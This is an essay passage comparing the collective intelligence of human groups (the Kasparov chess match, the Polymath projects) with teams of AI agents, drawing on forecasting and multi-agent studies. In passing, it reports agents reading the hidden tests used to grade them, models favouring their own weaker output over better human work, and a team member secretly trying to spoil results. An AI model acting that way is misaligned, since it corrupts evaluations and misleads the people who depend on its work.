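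The good moves came from a much smaller group. Microsoft, which sponsored the game, had appointed four teenage players as advisers. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, read the team's online forum and corresponded with stronger players, including grandmasters at a Russian chess club. She also published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the best replies to them and the reasons for rejecting each line. This helped people spend less time on ideas that others had already refuted.

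On the tenth move, Krush suggested an original idea that Kasparov later praised. From then until move 50, the World always played the move Krush recommended, even when the other three advisers disagreed. Kasparov thought he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. An earlier World Team, which played the former champion Anatoly Karpov without this kind of coordination, lost badly.

Nielsen concluded that the World Team was stronger than any of its members. That may be true, but nobody tested how well the best members could have played alone with a day for each move. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's article put Kasparov about 150 rating points above Alexander Khalifman, one of the grandmasters helping Krush. By the standard rating formula, Khalifman would score about 30 per cent of the points in ordinary games against Kasparov. He might have done better with a day to think,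 books to consult and a board to try out moves on.

The same commenter guessed that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together at this pace would be favourites against Kasparov. If so, most of the gain came from a handful of experts, and the other 50,000 people contributed little besides publicity. Kasparov also felt he was really playing Krush's team, but Krush disagreed and said many other people's suggestions had mattered.

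Yudkowsky reached the opposite conclusion to Nielsen. He argued that about 5,000 human brains had failed to beat one because they could share their thoughts only through speech and writing. But he later added that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum, which substantially weakened the evidence. Kasparov also had help from strong players and a chess program, so the game was between two groups.

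Later games do not settle the matter. *The Greatest Chess Playing Entity on Earth?* (Chess Aficionado, 2008) describes contests on chessgames.com in which a World Team again voted on its moves against a single opponent. Both sides could use computers, which makes it harder to tell how much the people contributed.

### The Polymath projects

Mathematics is a better test of whether a crowd can find something new. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together in public. He invited readers to post even small or half-formed ideas so that others could develop them.

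The first project, later called Polymath1, looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is about a version of noughts and crosses played on a grid with three cells along each side and any number of dimensions. For any percentage, however small, marking that percentage of the cells must complete a line if the grid has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it relied on advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

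Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, totalling 170,000 words, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. They mostly did not plan their work in advance. They also extended the proof to grids with more than three cells along each side, and published it under the shared name D.H.J. Polymath.

In 2011 Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed the project's record and found that a small percentage of participants had written most of the content. Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields medallists, were among the most active. But Cranshaw and Kittur also found that almost every participant had contributed something influential. A count of comments understates what the less active members added, since one useful remark can redirect everybody else's work.

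Most of the effort of coordinating went into reading. Participants posted 800 comments in 37 days, or about 22 a day. If a participant needed five minutes to understand each one, keeping up took nearly two hours a day. With ten times as many people commenting at the same rate, it would have taken 18 hours a day. Somebody would have had to summarise the discussion or split it into separate groups, and the unexpected connections that made the project attractive would have become harder to notice.

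In the later Polymath8 project, the group made very large improvements, but individuals supplied the two main breakthroughs. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Polymath8 reduced that figure to 4,680. James Maynard, working independently, then found a new method that brought it down to 600, and the project used his method, with his help, to reach 246.

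In 2010, participants in Polymath5 tried and failed to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1. Tao solved it in 2015, using a simplification the project had found and a connection that a commenter had pointed out on his blog. The solution might have taken much longer without these contributions.

None of these projects had a control group. Gowers and Tao might have found the first proof together without 25 other people, and the successful projects are better known than those that stalled. Still, the results count against a strict version of the claim that groups lack depth. Nobody knew beforehand how to divide these problems; the participants worked it out as they went. But their methods depended on some members understanding almost everything the others wrote, so the projects were still limited by what one person can hold in mind.

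### Routes to stronger groups

Better software would mainly reduce duplicated work and the time people spend finding out what others have done. Krush's analysis tree did this with 1990s technology. But people take in speech and text at no more than 60 bits per second by a rough estimate, while the optic nerve carries around ten million. Software can choose better material for people to read, which would let more of them work together, but it cannot transfer one person's full understanding to another.

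Another cost is the effort and information that people withhold, which incentives can address. Bostrom wrote that status contests and the concealment of information make organisations less intelligent, and suggested that reliable lie detection might help. Credit also matters, because a mathematician who makes one decisive comment under a shared pseudonym may have little to show an employer. Yudkowsky speculated that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", after which other talented people stop trying because the important positions seem taken. If so, splitting a company into small independent units would help, though he admitted that the mechanism was not especially plausible.

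Internal prediction markets could help information get past managers. Employees who know that a project will be late can profit by betting on it, without persuading their boss. Arbital notes that very few companies use such markets, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. A determined company could remove that political obstacle. A more basic limit is that markets only evaluate options that somebody has already thought of. Nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear plant, as the comment on AI Impacts' article points out.

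Training would raise each member's ability and might also make members better at working together. In a 2015 study that AI Impacts describes, groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed groups. Earlier studies had found that newly formed groups did no better than individuals. But training takes a lot of effort because each person has to learn everything separately. Yudkowsky points out that the World Team could not copy its best player's skill into the other members. Giving everyone the same training also makes them more likely to make the same errors.

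These routes would add to each other, but removing waste can only achieve so much with a fixed number of people. For example, a researcher who works eight hours a day, loses half of that to meetings and administration, and spends a quarter of the rest repeating other people's work has three hours left for new work.

| Change | Hours of new work per day | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | none |
| No duplicated work | 4 | 33% |
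| No meetings or administration | 6 | 100% |
| Neither | 8 | 167% |

Even a perfect organisation would get only 2.7 times as much work from this person. That would be an extraordinary improvement for a university or company, but it is hardly the vast margin in Bostrom's definition. To improve much further, a group would have to use the lower coordination costs to add many more useful members, or to solve problems that no amount of the old kind of work would have solved. MacIver's complaint that people rarely design groups deliberately applies here, because nobody has tried many ways of organising thousands of people around a single hard problem.

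## Human groups compared with AI systems, 2023 to 2026

A team of AI agents is also a collective, so comparing it with a group of people shows how well human groups perform by current standards. The comparison can also separate the coordination costs specific to humans from those that any group faces. An agent here means a language model that can act over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code.

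### Forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a fairly clean comparison between people and AI systems, because both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of the top ten AI programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score for each season. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

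| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. As late as December 2025, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cited this kind of tournament as evidence that human experts were still well ahead. By summer 2026 the lead was far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

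Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best people. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. Beating individual entrants does not show that the AI would beat the average of all the human entrants' forecasts, which would probably do better than most of them.

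The strongest claim for AI comes from ForecastBench, a test that includes superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute extrapolated their scores to newer questions, a method it acknowledged becomes less reliable with time.

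In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The AI systems tied with a nominal group, and nobody has yet compared them on this test with superforecasters working as a team.

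AI systems also get help from human crowds. On some ForecastBench questions, they are given the current price on a prediction market, which already combines many people's judgements. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had improved on the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

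Models forecast much worse when they can't look anything up. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models using only what they had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, picked the right side 63.5 per cent of the time. But it was too confident, so its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.273, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 per cent. The best forecasting systems can search for recent news and market prices, so part of their success depends on information that people gathered and shared.

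### Proofs and everyday research

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond parity with humans. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours 440 people work in a year.

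No human group had managed this in decades of trying, but credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The result also doesn't show how much the agents gained by working together. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should compare a team of agents with a single agent given the same total computing budget, which is the equal-labour baseline from the bridge example. Without that comparison, a large team's success may only reflect how much computing it used.

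In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The first version had 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 20 working years to read it. A version with 76,000 lines followed within a week. Automatic checking lets a group rely on an argument that no member has read in full, so the group is less limited by what one person can understand.

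A person working with an AI system achieved this result, so it doesn't show what mathematicians could do without AI and isn't a clean test of AI alone.

AI systems perform less well at ordinary research work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own projects. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

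The difference probably arises because a computer can check a proof, but no existing program can check whether a report has found the important point. Hu and colleagues found that groups of people also did best when they could verify an answer. When they can't, an organisation needs members with good judgement, and Epoch's results suggest that AI systems do not yet match the judgement of Epoch's staff.

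### Costs that come from being human

Agent teams avoid some of the problems that limit human groups. The newcomers Brooks described needed a month of a colleague's time for training. In the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained, every agent runs on the same model, so a newly hired specialist has the same general skills as its colleagues. It starts work with a description of its role and still has to read up on the project, but nobody has to stop work to teach it.

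Agents also read much faster than people. To estimate how long their agents' work would take, Zarov and colleagues assumed that an agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, where a token is roughly three-quarters of a word. At that rate, an agent could read the entire 170,000-word discussion from the first Polymath project in about 15 seconds. A person reading 240 words a minute would need almost 12 hours. Keeping up with a large discussion would therefore take agents much less time than it took the mathematicians, although reading a text does not guarantee understanding it.

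Turnover is also less of a problem for AI systems, because a company can keep a copy of a model indefinitely. But agents still lose knowledge on long projects, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and the agent has to summarise or drop its earlier work. Anything it did not write down is lost, much as when an employee leaves without documenting a design.

Motivation problems in groups may not be limited to humans. Zarov and colleagues had their agents play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pool that benefits everyone. Midway through training, agents contributed 81 per cent of what they had. This later fell to 31 per cent and recovered only to about half by the end. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94 to 97 per cent. These results come from a game, and on real work the same agents became more likely to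 offer teammates help. Still, they suggest that the incentive to hold back in a group, which Latane and colleagues described in people, does not depend on getting tired.

### Costs that agent teams also pay

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Each team had the same total text budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per task.

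| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents debating as equals | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| A coordinator with subordinates | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| A coordinator, with subordinates also talking to each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The debating agents did slightly better than a single agent but took more than three times as many turns. Because the token budget was the same, their turns had to be shorter. A single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, while the kind of team that took the most turns had about 110.

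Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these numbers:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. For ten agents this gives about 157 turns, or about 31 tokens per turn, which is barely a sentence. The exponent deserves some caution. The curve uses averages for each arrangement, and the arrangements differ in structure as well as size, so it may partly measure how much each structure encourages talking.

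The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than single agents. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. On a crafting task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Some teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the agent doing the crafting could have done both almost instantly. Faster communication would not have helped, because the work could not be usefully divided.

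Teams of agents also tended not to help when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer models can solve more of these tasks alone. If the threshold still applies, teams will be worth using for fewer of these tasks, though they may be worth using for harder ones.

In that study, the separate agents made a poor nominal group because nobody voted on their answers or picked the best, so mistakes went straight into the final result. Zarov and colleagues used a fairer version, in which eight agents worked separately and a ninth run of the same model chose one of their answers. Across 14 tests, an organisation that could hire up to eight specialists did less than one percentage point better on average than this group. On the tests where the organisation beat a normal single agent, a single agent that had to write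 as much as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the same gain, so most of the improvement came from doing more work rather than from cooperation.

The organisation did work faster. It finished in about a third of the time that the single agent needed to write the same amount, and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. Steps that had to be done in sequence still limited its speed. On most tests, 26 to 50 per cent of the organisation's text lay on the longest chain of dependent work, so as many as nine agents together produced text only two to four times as fast as one.

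In an organisation of AI agents, coordination took up 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. If every agent had dealt with every other at the rate seen in the smallest team, the share with eight would have been 96 per cent. The agents avoided this as human organisations do, by not all talking to each other. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested up to 32 agents on web development and found that the text used per agent was lowest at around eight. But total use kept rising, and they did not measure how quality varied with team size, so eight may not be the best number.

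### Messages and unowned interfaces

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message in 1,902 runs by teams of programming agents. On one task, the number of messages rose from 6 with two agents to 29 with four and 71 with eight. On a second task, the number of messages grew in proportion to team size raised to the power 1.92, close to the exponent of 2 expected from Brooks's pairwise argument.

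Most of that growth came from introductions. Agents contacted each other early on, and most pairs then exchanged few further messages. When Destefanis and Aste gave larger teams a longer task, so that every agent still had work, messages levelled off at about 47 per run with both eight and sixteen agents. The larger teams had switched from messaging individual agents to messaging the whole team at once.

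Counting messages may understate how much reading the switch to broadcasts added. With eight agents, the average run had about 35 messages to individuals and 12 broadcasts, or about 121 readings if everyone read every broadcast. With sixteen agents, it had about 12 individual messages and 34 broadcasts, or about 522 readings. On that assumption, doubling the team would have roughly quadrupled the reading, as the pairwise argument implies. Agents read quickly enough to handle this, unlike people in a large company who receive every announcement.

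Shared files worked better than messages on some tasks. When eight agents had to piece together a specification, requiring them to coordinate through files cut the amount of text they wrote by about 42 per cent. When each agent was responsible for one stage of a process, the same rule led them to write about 10 per cent more, because they were already passing their work on in files. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not make it a centre of communication or reliably improve results.

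One task was a program that calculated invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten runs because the agent calculating the tax and the agent formatting the invoice did not agree on whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end, even though the teams discussed rounding every time. Eight agents in a chain have seven boundaries between them, while two agents have only one, so dividing the same work among more agents created more places for such a disagreement.

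This is an integration cost that has little to do with human weaknesses. No agent was responsible for the decision that affected both steps, although the agents had enough time and skill and were willing to talk. The study's success rates call for some caution because the agents could reach the hidden tests used to grade them and sometimes read them, but that access makes the ten failures out of ten more striking.

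### Errors that AI models share

Copying a model avoids having to train each new agent separately, but it also copies the model's mistakes. Zarov's specialists differ only in what they have read and the roles they were given, so an agent reviewing another's work may miss the same errors.

Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. By the logic of effective crowd size, hundreds of such models may be equivalent to only a few independent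 ones.

The Metaculus results are consistent with this. The top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the bots had made independent errors, a team 27 times as large would usually have been more accurate, even if its typical member was much worse. The weaker bots therefore probably tended to err in the same direction, though Wilson's figures are not a direct test of this.

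Models do not all make the same errors, however, and teams often fail to take advantage of this. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested teams of four different models that discussed questions from five standard tests. It compared each team with an ideal selector that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. The teams scored 6 to 41 per cent lower than the selector. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, where the selector would have scored 47.5 per cent and the team scored 28 per cent.

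The ideal selector is a much higher standard than the best member, because it can pick a different model for each question. The best single model scored 29 per cent on the same test, only one point above the team. On four of the five tests, the team finished within two points of its best member. When the researchers told teams which model was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The models therefore had complementary knowledge, but the teams were poor at identifying which model to rely on for each question.

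Even when agents knew who the expert was, they tended to propose a compromise. In the survival exercises and a similar task, this got worse as teams grew from two to eight. Compromise is an easy way to reach agreement, but it reduces the influence of anyone who is unusually right or wrong. One benefit was that a member secretly trying to spoil the result did little damage.

### AI as an aid to human groups

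AI might also help people with the slow parts of coordination. In 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants developed ideas for real product problems, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. The researchers randomly gave half of the individuals and half of the pairs access to AI, and expert judges scored the proposals.

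| Arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

Adding a partner improved the average proposal by 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. If the goal is average quality, two people with AI would do better to work on separate problems. But pairs with AI were more likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, which may matter more to a company that develops only its best ideas.

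AI also partly substituted for the partner's knowledge. Technical specialists working without AI mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial specialists proposed commercial ones, but both produced more balanced proposals when they used it. This makes it easier to combine knowledge, because one person can draw on both fields without a meeting. The experiment used one-day workshops, so it did not test whether anyone could turn those proposals into products more cheaply.

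In larger groups, somebody has to read everyone's opinion and find a position most members can accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator for this job. People in small groups wrote down their views on a political question. The system drafted a statement for the group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

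A mediator of this kind could in principle serve thousands of people, because it could read their comments in minutes. But the mediation experiment measured whether people agreed, not whether they were right. In Tausczik and Huang's experiment, large groups collected nearly all the facts and still could not settle on an answer. An AI mediator might have helped them agree, but a statement designed to satisfy most members could also have favoured the popular but wrong candidate.

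In software, faster individual work has not led to proportionally more finished products. A 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output using AI. They doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. In another 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not keep pace either.

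Amdahl's law can account for a gap of this size. If coding originally made up about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing, and getting separate pieces to work together. Some of the extra code may also have gone into projects that nobody intended to release, which would produce the same gap without any bottleneck.

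*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) cites similar data from 2025. Among more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams, those using AI wrote more code, but their companies did not deliver software measurably faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the size of the effect is probably out of date.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang also offers a mathematical model of why this might happen. It treats a project as a long series of decisions. AI can make the routine decisions correctly, but a person has to make the novel ones, meaning those where the AI cannot predict what the person would want. The person also has to check the AI's work and fix its errors.

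Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions, 10 per cent of them novel, and checking a decision takes a twentieth as long as making one. The person makes the 100 novel decisions and spends the equivalent of another 50 on checking, a total of 150 before any corrections. That is far less than 1,000, but a project twice as large still takes twice the effort. In the model, better AI lowers the effort per decision, but effort still grows in proportion to project size unless AI removes the need for human involvement altogether. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

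The model's prediction about teams is less obvious. The time a team of n people takes to finish is

time = cE/n + βn + γτn,

where E is the size of the project and c is the human effort per decision. The second term is the ordinary cost of coordinating people, set by β. The third is the cost of fitting their output together, which grows with τ, the amount each person produces with AI. The fastest team has √(cE/(β + γτ)) members.

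The following table uses Liang's example figures. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the same formula to a project ten times as large.

| Output per person | Best team size | Time to finish | Best size for a project ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 | 316 |
| 2 times as much | 60 | 84 | 189 |
| 5 times as much | 32 | 63 | 100 |
| 10 times as much | 18 | 55 | 58 |

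When AI makes each person ten times as productive, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18, and the project takes a little over half as long. Most of the reduction comes from having less human work to share, which alone would bring the best size down to 32. The effort of integrating the extra output accounts for the rest.

These numbers illustrate a model, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them. The prediction of smaller teams also assumes that projects stay the same size. If AI makes people more productive, organisations may attempt more ambitious projects. With a fivefold gain in productivity and a project ten times as large, the best team again has 100 people. The third term is also uncertain, because AI could do some of the integration work as well as add to it.

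The events of autumn 2026 most clearly challenge the assumption that novel decisions need a person. Liang wrote in March that AI would be mediocre at pushing the frontier of knowledge, but by November it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Liang had allowed that formal checking might free AI from human judgement in fields such as mathematics. The model remains more plausible for work like Epoch's, in which somebody still has to decide what is worth finding out and whether the answer is good.
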